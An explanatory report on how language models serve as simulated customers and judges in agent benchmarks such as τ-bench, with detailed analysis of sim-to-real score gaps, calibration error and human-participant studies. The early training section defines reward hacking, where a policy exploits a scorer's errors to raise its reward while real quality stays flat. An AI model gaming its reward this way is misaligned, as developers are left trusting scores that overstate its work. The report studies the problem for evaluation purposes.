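# Simulated users and language-model judges: sim-to-real gaps and distribution shift in measured agent performance

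## How language models stand in for users and graders

A language-model agent is a large language model (a program that learns to write from large amounts of text) with access to tools such as a customer database or a booking system. Such agents rebook flights, process returns and help people draft documents, usually over several turns of conversation. To test an agent, a developer needs someone to play the user and someone to grade the conversation afterwards. Training an agent requires both for thousands of conversations.

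Language models now do much of the work of playing users and grading agents. A *simulated user* is a language model that plays the person the agent is serving. A *judge* is a language model, prompted or specially trained, that scores the agent's output. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites benchmarks that use simulated users in customer service, software engineering, clinical diagnosis and social interaction.

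Using language models as simulated users and graders is cheap and repeatable, and it spares real customers the mistakes of a half-trained agent. But it also makes the agent's measured performance depend on two other models, so replacing either one can change the score even when the agent hasn't changed. The agent may also have adapted to those particular models during training.

### From conversation to reward

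*MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical pipeline. The agents are Qwen3 models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o plays the customer. At each step the agent either calls a tool and receives the database's output, or writes a message and receives GPT-4o's reply. An episode runs for at most 30 turns and earns a reward of 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. With 165 tasks, eight attempts at each and 25 passes through the set, training takes roughly 33,000 conversations, far too many for people to play the customer.

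The scorer in that pipeline is a *rule-based verifier*, a program that checks the outcome. Many tasks have no outcome that a program can check. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants for open-ended conversation, such as help with a piece of writing. Two language models read each finished conversation and gave it a whole-number score from 0 to 10, and the average of the two scores was the reward. The judges also received a summary of what the user wanted, which the assistant never received, so they could check whether the assistant had worked out the user's goal. A developer can instead train a *reward model* on people's preferences or ratings and use its numerical output as the reward.

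Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. (Researchers call a model under this kind of training a *policy*.) Both teams used group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy attempts the same task several times, and each attempt *i* with reward *r* gets an "advantage":

advantage of *i* = (*r* of *i* − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

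Training raises the probability of the words in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep the changes small. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the rewards provide no training signal.

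*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with other attempts at the same prompt. If a simulated user gives every detail in its opening message, attempts in which the agent asks good questions score no better than attempts in which it asks none, so training does not favor asking. Zhao and colleagues leave the user's messages and the tool outputs out of the training loss, so the policy does not learn to imitate the user. The user's replies still affect what the policy learns, because they determine which situations arise and which attempts end well.

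The scorer's errors enter the same calculation, so a bad attempt that the scorer wrongly passes gets the same +1.73 as a good one. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that methods of this family rely fully on the reward signal, although nobody can guarantee that it is reliable on complex tasks. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy raises its training reward by exploiting the scorer's errors while the quality the developer wanted stays flat or falls.

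### τ-bench

Much of the evidence on simulated users comes from one benchmark, τ-bench ("tau-bench"), which also supplied Zhao and colleagues' training tasks. It contains 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each task has an instruction that only the simulated user receives, a database that the agent can read and change through tools, and company rules that the agent must follow.

In one airline task, the customer is instructed to ask to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day and, if a change is impossible, to ask the agent to cancel and rebook. The rules forbid changing basic economy tickets or cancelling them more than 24 hours after booking. The customer's ticket is basic economy and was booked 21 hours ago, so the agent should refuse the change, cancel the ticket and book a new one. It can work this out only by talking to the customer and looking up the reservation.

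An agent earns 1 on a task if it meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The final database must be identical to the one correct outcome on file, and the agent's messages must contain any information the task required it to pass on, which a program checks by searching for the expected strings (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, *Lost in Simulation*, 2026). Zhao and colleagues dropped the message requirement for training because they found that it got in the way of learning to use the tools. So if a task requires an agent to change an order and tell the customer how many shirts are in stock, an agent that only changes the order correctly earns 1 in their training and 0 on the original benchmark. The scoring therefore differed between training and testing, even though no language model was involved in it.

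A check of this kind is objective but narrow. Zhou and colleagues note that it can reject a resolution that a customer would accept, that it gives the same mark to a completed task and a correct refusal, and that later audits found faults in some tasks and rewards. Error-prone simulated users are a separate problem because they make it hard to tell an agent's mistakes from simulation noise, as Sierra concedes in *benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios*, its account of the successor τ²-bench. In the new telecom tasks, Sierra therefore ties the simulated user to the state of the environment and limits its actions to a set of tools.

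### What robotics already knew

Roboticists met the same problem decades earlier. In the 1990s Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, simulated a small two-wheeled robot to test whether careful validation and a proper treatment of noise could fix the known failings of naive simulation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, varied simulated images so much, rather than making them realistic, that the real world might look like one more variation. An object detector trained only on those images located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. Zhou and colleagues cite this paper for the term "Sim2Real gap".

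Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two quantities that people often run together. The *reality gap* is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. The *performance gap* is the difference between one policy's expected score in each:

performance gap = | score in simulation − score in reality |

*A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) treats the sim-to-real gap as a signed difference, so a positive gap means the robot performed better in simulation than in reality. It adds that a good simulator should also rank policies in the same order as reality does. Aljalbout and colleagues stress that a policy may transfer well from an inaccurate simulator if it is robust to the differences. By the same reasoning, a simulated user might yield a usable score even if it sounds nothing like a person,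 and might fail to do so even if it is convincing. For agents, "sim-to-real gap" means the difference between an agent's performance with simulated users or judges and its performance with people.

In reinforcement learning, the *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next situation, given the current one and the agent's action. For a robot arm, friction and gravity determine these probabilities. Suh and colleagues argue that for a conversational agent the user does, because the user's reaction to each message determines what the agent faces next. A language model told to play a customer reacts predictably, which makes the transition function close to deterministic, whereas real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and lose patience. An agent trained only with simulated customers has therefore seen only a small part of the range of conversations it will meet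 later.

Policies can also exploit a simulator's errors. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) warns that the learner can overfit to features that do not occur in the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues include wrong assumptions about simulated humans among the errors a robot's policy could exploit.

The analogy with robotics is weaker for diagnosis. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends replaying identical commands in simulation and on hardware and comparing the responses. Researchers cannot do exactly this with a customer, who would remember the first conversation and respond differently in the second. Comparisons between simulated and human users therefore have to average over many people.

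Robotics also has a counterpart to the faulty judge, which *Physical AI* calls an objective gap. The simulator records a success when a part reaches the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. Better physics alone would not fix this. Zhou and colleagues make the same distinction for simulated users. A *behavioural gap* means that the simulated user acts differently from people, while an *evaluative gap* means that the automatic score differs from people's own verdict.

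### Taking a score apart

S(agent; user, scorer) denotes an agent's average score over a set of tasks when it talks to a given user and a given scorer marks the results. The user influences which conversations take place, and the scorer assigns each one a number. A tester can therefore run a new scorer over stored transcripts, but needs new conversations to try a new user.

A fixed agent's score, S, can change because the user or the scorer changed. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and the benchmark's own check as the scorer, but varied the model that played the customer. The success rate moved by up to nine percentage points. The agent was not trained between those runs, so adaptation cannot explain the difference. A second distortion occurs when an agent adapts to a particular user or scorer during training, and part of its improvement disappears when that user or scorer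 is replaced. The two distortions can occur together, and a single falling score is not enough to tell them apart.

Take an invented example, a trained agent with scores out of 100.

| User | Scorer | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training user (simulated) | Training judge | 80 | |
| Second simulated user | Training judge | 74 | −6 |
| People | Training judge | 66 | −8 |
| People | People | 60 | −6 |

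The developer would have reported a score of 80, and people would have given 60. Of that 20-point drop, 6 points appear when another simulated user is used, 8 when people replace that simulator, and 6 when people do the scoring.

The total drop depends only on the first and last rows, but its split between the user and the judge depends on which was replaced first. Suppose the tester had replaced the judge first, and human raters had given the agent's conversations with the training user a 77. Replacing the judge would then have lowered the score by 3 points rather than 6, and replacing the user would have lowered it by 17 rather than 14. This happens whenever a judge's leniency varies with the conversation. With a tidy, cooperative user, the agent's answers might be mostly right, so the judge and the human raters nearly agree. With real customers, the agent might more often send a polite,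 well-organised reply that misses the request but that the judge still passes. Three points come from the combination of real users and a lenient judge, and no accounting rule can show that they belong to one or the other. A tester who reports a split should state the order of the replacements.

The 6 and the 8 should also be interpreted carefully, because a second simulator's score may not fall between the first simulator's score and the score with people. If the second simulator had been harsher than people and produced a score of 62, the table would have shown a rise of 4 at the next step.

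### Why the untrained agent has to sit the same test

The agent's score may have fallen from 80 to 74 because the second simulated user withholds information or words its requests badly, making it harder to serve. Any agent would then score lower with it, including one that had never trained against a simulator, so the table is not enough to conclude that this agent overfitted to its training user.

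The remedy is to run the agent from before training with both users, under the same judge. The trained agent's drop then splits exactly:

drop of the trained agent = drop of the untrained agent + shrinkage of the training gain

The trained agent scores 80 with the training user and 74 with the second user. Suppose the untrained agent scores 60 with the training user. If it scores 54 with the second user, training added 20 points with either user, and the whole 6-point drop reflects a harder user. If it scores 60 with the second user, the gain shrinks from 20 points to 14, so *transfer*, the share of a training gain that remains after the user is replaced, is 70 per cent. If it scores 50 with the second user, the gain grows to 24 points even though the trained agent's score fell.

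Suh and colleagues tested assistants with simulated users. One was a language model prompted to play a person, and another was a model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. The assistant trained with the prompted user scored 88.5 with that user and 72.9 with the fine-tuned one, a drop of 15.6 points. The untrained assistant's score also fell, from 68.5 to 60.9, so about half of the trained assistant's drop came from the judges' scores running lower with the fine-tuned user. The gain from training was 20.0 points with the prompted user and 12.0 with the fine-tuned one, so 60 per cent of it transferred.

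Suh and colleagues caution that scores with different test users are not directly comparable, since cooperative simulators elicit higher scores. Subtracting the untrained agent's score helps, but it assumes that a point means the same near 88 as near 68, and a high score has more room to drop. A useful check is to compare two trained agents that start with similar scores. With the prompted user, their assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 88.7, almost the same as an assistant trained with a different user. With another fine-tuned simulator, not used to train either assistant, the first scored 82.8 and the second 73.0. A scale effect would have lowered both scores about equally, so the choice of training user must account for most of that difference.

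Researchers can use the same subtraction when the judge changes and the user stays fixed, by scoring the untrained agent under both judges and comparing the gains. Whether the user or the judge changes, a gain that shrinks has two possible explanations. The policy may have learned a trick that works only on the user or judge it was trained with, or it may have learned something sound that it has fewer chances to show with the new one. Researchers have to read the conversations to tell which.

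## Measuring how far a simulated user moves an agent's score

Two research teams paid people to play the customer in τ-bench in place of a language model, and measured how far this change alone moved an agent's score. Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o as the agent on 18 retail tasks, while Zhou and colleagues used the newer GPT-5.2 on all 165 tasks. Neither team trained its agent, and both scored it with the benchmark's own check.

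### Changing only the simulated user

Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with each other before comparing them with people. They ran the GPT-4o agent on all 115 retail tasks three times with each of four models as the customer.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate (%) | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8 | 1.2 |
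| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9 | 3.5 |

The lowest and highest scores differ by 8.9 points, with a standard error of about 2.8 points based on three runs each. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, even though it is the largest of six pairwise differences. The other three models score within 4.3 points of each other, and their ranges overlap.

It is less clear why Sonnet 4.5 makes the agent look better. It may play the customer more competently. It also came out after the benchmark, so the tasks may have been in its training data, and Seshadri and colleagues found the two explanations hard to separate. Anyone comparing two published scores should check that both came from the same simulated user, because a 9-point gap could easily be mistaken for a difference in ability.

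### People in 18 retail tasks

To choose tasks of varying difficulty for the comparison with people, Seshadri and colleagues ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They grouped the tasks by success rate, which gave six levels from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 20, and took three tasks from each level. They also removed names and personality cues, such as "You are detail-oriented", from the instructions so that these would not affect how anyone played the customer.

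They then recruited about 40 people for each of nine groups, defined by country, dialect and age, though they found only 22 for one group. Each person completed four tasks in a chat window, two from the three harder levels and two from the three easier ones.

With participants from the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time. With simulated customers it averaged 50.0 per cent on the same tasks. The overall inflation was therefore about 5 points, which is modest, but an average can hide errors that cancel out. Seshadri and colleagues therefore adapted a measure called *expected calibration error*, which statisticians use to check whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right:

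calibration error = sum over levels of (share of human conversations at that level × | success rate with people − success rate with simulated users |)

The vertical bars make every difference positive, so an overestimate at one level cannot offset an underestimate at another. A value of 0 would mean that simulated users and people produced the same success rate at every level.

The US figure was 15.1 points. Two levels of simulated success account for more than half of it. On tasks where simulated customers never succeeded, people succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time, an error of 30.8 points. On tasks where simulated customers succeeded 60 per cent of the time, people succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time, an error of 21.0 points. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make hard tasks look too hard and moderate tasks look too easy. They kept that conclusion in the version published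 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

### How much of that error five runs can produce

The conclusion about hard tasks is weaker than it looks, because a task can end up in the bottom level through bad luck. An agent that solves a task 20 per cent of the time still has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If the task is run again, with any customer, the success rate will probably rise. This is *regression to the mean*, in which a second measurement tends to be less extreme because extreme results are partly luck.

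Fresh simulated runs of the 18 chosen tasks would have removed the problem, but the published numbers indicate that Seshadri and colleagues used the same five runs twice, first to sort the tasks and then as the simulated success rates. Their combined error for the 0 and 60 per cent levels is 25.9, exactly the average of 30.8 − 0 and 60 − 39.0. Their simulated average of 50.0 per cent also matches what three tasks at each level must produce.

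A rough estimate of this effect assumes that the tasks' long-run success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. A task that succeeded in *k* of five runs then has an expected long-run rate of (*k* + 1) ÷ 7, which is 14 per cent rather than 0 at the bottom level and 86 per cent rather than 100 at the top. The mismatch averages 8.6 points over the six levels. Having only three tasks per level adds more chance error, so even a perfect simulator, one that affected the agent exactly as people do, would have shown a calibration error of roughly 11 points in this design. If the agent nearly always or nearly never solves most of the tasks, the figure is closer to 8 or 9. The measured error of 15.1 points is a little higher than either estimate.

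The direction of the error at the two ends was also fixed in advance. Where the simulated rate is zero, people can only do as well or better, so any success counts as an underestimate by the simulator. At the 60 per cent level, the error could have gone either way. Regression to the mean predicts about 57 per cent there, and people reached 39.0. But the simulated figure comes from just 15 conversations, which gives it a standard error of about 13 points, and all three tasks might have been unusual.

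In a later experiment, the same team told the simulated customer to use polite phrases sparingly and reran the 18 tasks. Eleven tasks changed level, which the team took as a sign that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt. But under the same even-spread assumption, about 11 would change level in a rerun with the same prompt.

This also makes the reported effects on calibration hard to interpret. The reduced-politeness prompt lowered the error by 6.2 points for Indian participants and raised it by 2.4 for US speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a local first name and home city did not visibly change how the customer wrote, but it lowered the error by 7.9 points for India and raised it by 8.6 for Kenya. Re-sorting the tasks could easily produce changes this large.

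### Which people

The differences between groups of participants are more reliable because they don't depend on the simulator. All participants had the same agent and the same tasks.

| Participants | Agent's success rate (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| US, Standard American English, 35–54 | 52.2 | 11.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55+ | 52.1 | 14.5 |
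| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 35–54 | 39.9 | 21.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55+ | 33.4 | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6 per cent of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent for speakers of African American Vernacular English. After adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, Seshadri and colleagues found that the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English. Among people over 55, the odds were about 3.5 times as high, although that estimate includes the group with only 22 members. The differences between countries could be due to chance.

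The simulated average of 50.0 per cent almost matches the agent's success rate with one group of Americans and overstates its success rate with another by more than 10 points, so the gap between simulated and human users depends on who the humans are. The US figure of 45.2 per cent comes from a sample in which nearly half the participants spoke African American Vernacular English, so it is not an estimate for American customers in general. The study also cannot isolate dialect as the cause of the difference, because it recruited White participants who described their English as mostly standard and Black participants who described theirs as mostly African American Vernacular, and the groups may differ in other ways.

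Conversations with simulated customers took about 16 turns and those with people about 15, with similar numbers of words in each. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind, matched for difficulty, and decided who had caused each failure. They blamed the agent for 48.9 per cent of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5 per cent of those with people, and blamed the customer for 40.0 per cent and 62.2 per cent respectively. A developer who studies only simulated failures will therefore spend more time on the agent's execution errors and less on helping it cope with a confused customer. τ-bench also counts every failure against the agent, including the four in ten simulated failures that the simulated customer caused.

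### 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou and colleagues ran a larger study. They recruited 451 people in the United States and collected three batches of conversations, each covering all 165 retail and airline tasks. They then ran 31 simulated users three times each on the same tasks with the same agent. Of these simulated users, 27 were general-purpose models and four were models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate people or play characters.

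The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching as high as 77.8 per cent, an inflation of 14.2 points. It did worse with all four specialised simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the specialised models' difficulty following complicated role-playing instructions, rather than to more realistic behaviour. A lower score with a simulator is therefore not evidence that the simulator behaves more like people.

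They also calculated a calibration error, after dividing the tasks into five difficulty levels of equal width. They measured a task's difficulty by the agent's average success rate across all 31 simulators, which drew on about 93 conversations rather than five. Luck therefore has far less influence on the levels, and regression to the mean should be slight.

Zhou and colleagues had three batches, so they could also compare people with people. The calibration error between batches was 0.081, or 8.1 points. One batch has 165 conversations, or about 33 per level if the levels are equally full. Two samples of 33 with the same underlying success rate of 64 per cent will differ by about 9 points on average, so a calibration error of 8 points in this study is compatible with no real difference.

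| User compared with the human batches | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Other people | 0.081 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.081 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.096 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.119 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.172 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.339 |

GPT-4o exceeds the human figure by 1.5 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't exceed it. The true excess could be a little larger, because a perfect simulator might score slightly below 0.081. Its success rates are averaged over three runs, which makes them steadier than those of a single human batch. The best simulators still come close to people on this measure, but the worst don't, and GPT-3.5-turbo's 0.339 is far too high to be noise.

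Calibration errors from studies of different sizes are not comparable, because the part due to chance shrinks as the number of tasks grows. In Zhou and colleagues' results, for example, GPT-5-mini has a calibration error of 0.102 on the full 165 tasks and 0.18 on a subset of 50. Chance error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so it would be about 1.8 times as large on the subset, which is close to the observed increase. Studies that report this measure should also report the human-to-human figure for the same tasks.

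The error also depends on the agent. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the GPT-5.2 agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the calibration error of GPT-3.5-turbo as the simulated user fell from 0.339 to 0.105. They had no human conversations with the Gemini agent, so they kept the human conversations with GPT-5.2 as the reference. This makes the new figure hard to interpret, but it suggests that a simulator validated with one agent needs to be checked again when the agent changes.

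### Why one study finds inflation and the other finds errors in both directions

In both studies, the agent's average score was mostly higher with general-purpose simulators than with people. The gap was 4.8 points for Seshadri and colleagues' US participants and up to 14.2 points in Zhou and colleagues' study. The studies appear to disagree because they summarise the results in different ways.

Zhou and colleagues' main comparison uses the success rate over the whole benchmark, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Seshadri and colleagues report the error at each level separately, and their bottom level could only show an underestimate. Their sample also gives hard tasks more weight than the benchmark does. Its average success rate with simulated customers is 50.0 per cent, compared with 67.8 per cent for the full retail set. Reweighting the sample to match the benchmark's mix of tasks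 would reduce the influence of the level where simulated customers looked too harsh.

Seshadri and colleagues also compared people with only one simulator, GPT-4o, which had produced one of the lower scores of the four models they compared. If they had used Sonnet 4.5, the overall inflation would probably have been larger. The two studies used different agents as well, and neither tested more than one agent with human users, so nobody knows how much the choice of agent matters.

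Zhou and colleagues' data also show errors in both directions. No simulator raised the overall success rate by more than 14.2 points, so GPT-3.5-turbo's 33.9-point calibration error must include large underestimates. An evaluator can expect a general-purpose simulator to inflate scores somewhat on an ordinary mix of tasks, but these results don't justify subtracting a fixed amount from every simulated score.

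### How simulated customers behave

Zhou and colleagues examined the customers' messages to find the cause of the inflation. They grouped their measurements into four dimensions: communication style, information pattern (how much the customer reveals, and when), clarification (questions, doubt and certainty) and reaction to errors. A program computed most of the measurements by searching for words and patterns.

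| Dimension | One of its measurements | People | A simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Communication style | Messages with a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information pattern | Identifiers such as order numbers, per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
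| Reaction to errors | Messages that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed just those, added a user ID after the first attempt failed, and later wasn't sure which order was meant. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the name and postcode in a full sentence, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message, so its conversation took only three turns. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent, since the simulated customer removes the ambiguity and impatience that make customer service difficult.

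To compare a simulator with people on each measurement, they used the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

similarity = 2 × (the smaller of the two values) ÷ (sum of the two values) × 100

For GPT-4o's politeness, the formula gives 2 × 15.3 ÷ (49.0 + 15.3) × 100 ≈ 48. Identical values give 100. The result doesn't depend on which value is larger, so a simulator that hedges twice as often as people and one that hedges half as often both get 67. A dimension's score is the average over its measurements.

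The *User-Sim Index* then combines the four dimensions with the calibration error and with "Eval", a measure of how closely a model's quality ratings match people's (100 minus the average difference between them, as a percentage of the rating scale):

User-Sim Index = (style + information + clarification + error reaction + (1 − calibration error) × 100 + Eval) ÷ 6

For GPT-4o, the average is (31.5 + 84.4 + 74.6 + 72.4 + 90.4 + 73.7) ÷ 6 = 71.2. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest among the simulators, at 76.0. One batch of people scored 92.7 when compared with another batch.

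The index is a poor guide for someone who only wants simulated scores to match human ones. Calibration makes up one sixth of it and varies less between simulators than any of the four behavioural dimensions, so differences in behaviour easily outweigh differences in calibration. GPT-3.5-turbo has the worst calibration error of the 31 simulators and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the best, yet they score 62.1 and 60.3 on the index. Zhou and colleagues advise reading the components separately. They also note that the error-reaction dimension counts irritation and changes of approach anywhere in a conversation, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake.

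The index ranks simulators fairly consistently. When Zhou and colleagues re-tested five of them with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, the order stayed the same except that GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, which had been almost level, changed places.

Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the simulator with a persona prompt based on their findings. They instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask clarifying questions, push back and show frustration after errors. They compared this prompt with the standard one on 50 tasks.

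| Measurement | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages (%) | 11.0 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| Share of the customer's words in the first two messages (%) | 32.0 | 43.0 | 38.0 |
| Messages expressing uncertainty (%) | 6.0 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Messages with a long dash (%) | 1.7 | 59.0 | 73.0 |
| Messages showing emotion (%) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
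| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator became less polite and spread its information out more, as instructed. It also became twice as uncertain as people, and it showed less emotion than before despite the instruction to be frustrated. Calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. With 50 tasks, some of that rise may be due to chance, but there is no sign of improvement.

This result complicates the "easy mode" explanation. If politeness and early disclosure inflated the agent's score, reducing both should have brought it closer to the score with human customers, unless the other changes outweighed that effect. Zhou and colleagues show that simulated customers are more cooperative and that agents mostly succeed more often with them, but they never varied one behaviour at a time, so their study doesn't establish how much of the extra success is due to the cooperation.

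### What customers thought of the service

Participants also filled in a survey after each conversation, and Zhou and colleagues had language models rate the same conversations. They examined GPT-5.1's ratings in detail because its agreement with people was about average. It rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale, or 55 per cent of the scale's range. It also rated willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. It rated task completion 0.15 points lower than people did.

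Some of the difference in human-likeness may come from the interface, which showed participants the agent's intermediate reasoning and database lookups. Some participants complained that this made its replies seem long-winded. But the judge inflated a rating by half the scale, so its ratings clearly can't replace customers' own.

The benchmark's own pass-or-fail reward did not match people's opinions either. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that earned a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those that earned a reward of 1. The two groups of conversations received almost the same ratings for efficiency, smoothness and overall quality. The association between the reward and perceived task success was weak, at 0.168 on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means a perfect match, but chance would rarely produce it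 in 495 conversations. Zhou and colleagues' description of the reward as "orthogonal" to perceived quality is therefore slightly too strong for task success.

Some of this disagreement probably arises because customers wanted something the company doesn't allow, rather than from a fault in the reward. One of the survey's answers was that the task had failed because of a company policy, which the agent had clearly explained. Of the conversations with that answer, 81 per cent earned a reward of 1, which is correct if the agent was right to refuse. These conversations seem likely to be part of the 33 per cent.

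Some satisfied participants may instead have made a mistake themselves. Suppose a participant misreads the instructions and exchanges a lamp for the wrong model. The agent does as asked and the participant is content, but the final database differs from the reference database, so the reward is 0. This may be common, since Seshadri and colleagues attributed most of the failures they examined in conversations with people to the participant. In these cases, a low reward shows that the participant departed from the instructions, but it is little evidence of poor service.

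### What role-play and faulty tasks leave uncertain

The same problem affects the comparison between simulated users and people as a whole. In both studies, the people were acting from a description of someone else's order and wishes, and their pay did not depend on the outcome. Real customers already know what they want, so they would make fewer of the mistakes that come from misreading instructions. An agent might therefore do better with them than with participants, in which case simulated users would inflate its score less than the studies suggest. But real customers may also be vaguer, more impatient and more likely to ask for things that no benchmark task includes, which would make the inflation larger. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that playing a customer differs from having a genuine need, and neither study can show which effect is stronger.

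Quality control may have made the human participants look more like simulators. Zhou and colleagues included in the human baseline only conversations that GPT-5, acting as a judge, considered acceptable. One criterion was that the participant had followed the instructions with reasonable effort. On 51 conversations that one of the researchers had also labelled, the researcher agreed with 34 of the judge's 36 acceptances, but the judge rejected 6 of the 40 conversations that the researcher considered good. If the rejected participants were mostly the terse or careless ones, the agent's success rate with an unfiltered group would be lower than 63.6 per cent.

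The tasks also have faults. The maintainers of τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench, changed 29 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, according to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026). These included all seven tasks in which the paper had independently found company rules that allow more than one reasonable answer. Two of the seven depend on the same clause, but the maintainers permitted a workaround in one and required the agent to refuse it in the other.

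Seshadri and colleagues used only retail tasks, so the airline faults don't affect their results. Zhou and colleagues used all 50 airline tasks, which make up 30 per cent of their set. They note that task faults can change the absolute success rates, but that people and simulators faced the same tasks. That protects the comparison only if the faults affect both groups equally. If the rules allow two outcomes but the answer key lists only one, a simulated customer that follows its instructions word for word may reach the listed outcome more often than a person, who may accept the other. The fault would then add to the measured inflation, and measuring how much it adds would require repeating the study with people on the corrected tasks.

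## Checking a simulated user before using it

Few developers can recruit 451 people every time they change their simulated user, so they need cheaper checks. Some test whether the simulated user follows its instructions, and others test whether it resembles a person.

Following instructions can conflict with behaving like a real customer. Most of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues examined in conversations with people were the customer's fault, so a simulator that copied those participants faithfully would do badly on a test of whether it follows instructions. A benchmark needs a simulator that passes this test, because the answer key is only valid if the customer asks for what the instructions say, but a forecast of how an agent will do with real customers needs one that behaves like them.

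### Obeying the task's instructions

In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested GPT-5.5 as the agent with seven different language models simulating the customer. Each simulated customer was run once on each of 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, covering telecom support, airlines, retail and banking. The agent's mean reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796, depending on the customer model. Each mean has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so chance can't explain the whole range. But half of the range is due to GPT-5.4-mini, and the mean rewards with the other six models are too close together to rank those models reliably.

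Jain and Sandhu then scored the customers themselves. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight pass-or-fail criteria based on the customer's private instructions and the general guidelines for simulated users. Each criterion had to quote the passage that justified it. The *User Fidelity Score*, or UFS, is the share of episodes in which the customer met every criterion:

episode result = 1 if every criterion passes, otherwise 0

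UFS = sum of the episode results ÷ number of episodes

This is a strict standard. Tasks have 5.7 criteria on average, so a customer that met each criterion 97 per cent of the time would score only about 0.84 (0.97^5.7) if its mistakes were independent.

In one telecom episode, Qwen3.6-35B, playing the customer, opened the conversation with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." The guidelines tell the customer to wait until the agent asks for such details. Because the scores on each criterion are multiplied together, the episode's result would be 0 even if the customer met every other criterion. The agent still completed the task and earned a reward of 1. Across the study, 24.4 per cent of the episodes in which the agent succeeded contained a violation by the customer.

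| Simulated user | Agent's mean reward | UFS | Agent's reward, telecom | UFS, telecom | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.796 | 0.864 | 0.965 | 0.711 | $0.056 |
| Gemma 31B | 0.737 | 0.845 | 0.912 | 0.781 | $0.018 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.784 | 0.778 | 0.947 | 0.474 | $0.184 |
| Gemma 26B | 0.720 | 0.759 | 0.833 | 0.588 | $0.015 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.720 | 0.752 | 0.947 | 0.737 | $0.006 |
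| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.779 | 0.612 | 0.895 | 0.254 | $0.025 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.644 | 0.599 | 0.895 | 0.325 | $0.014 |

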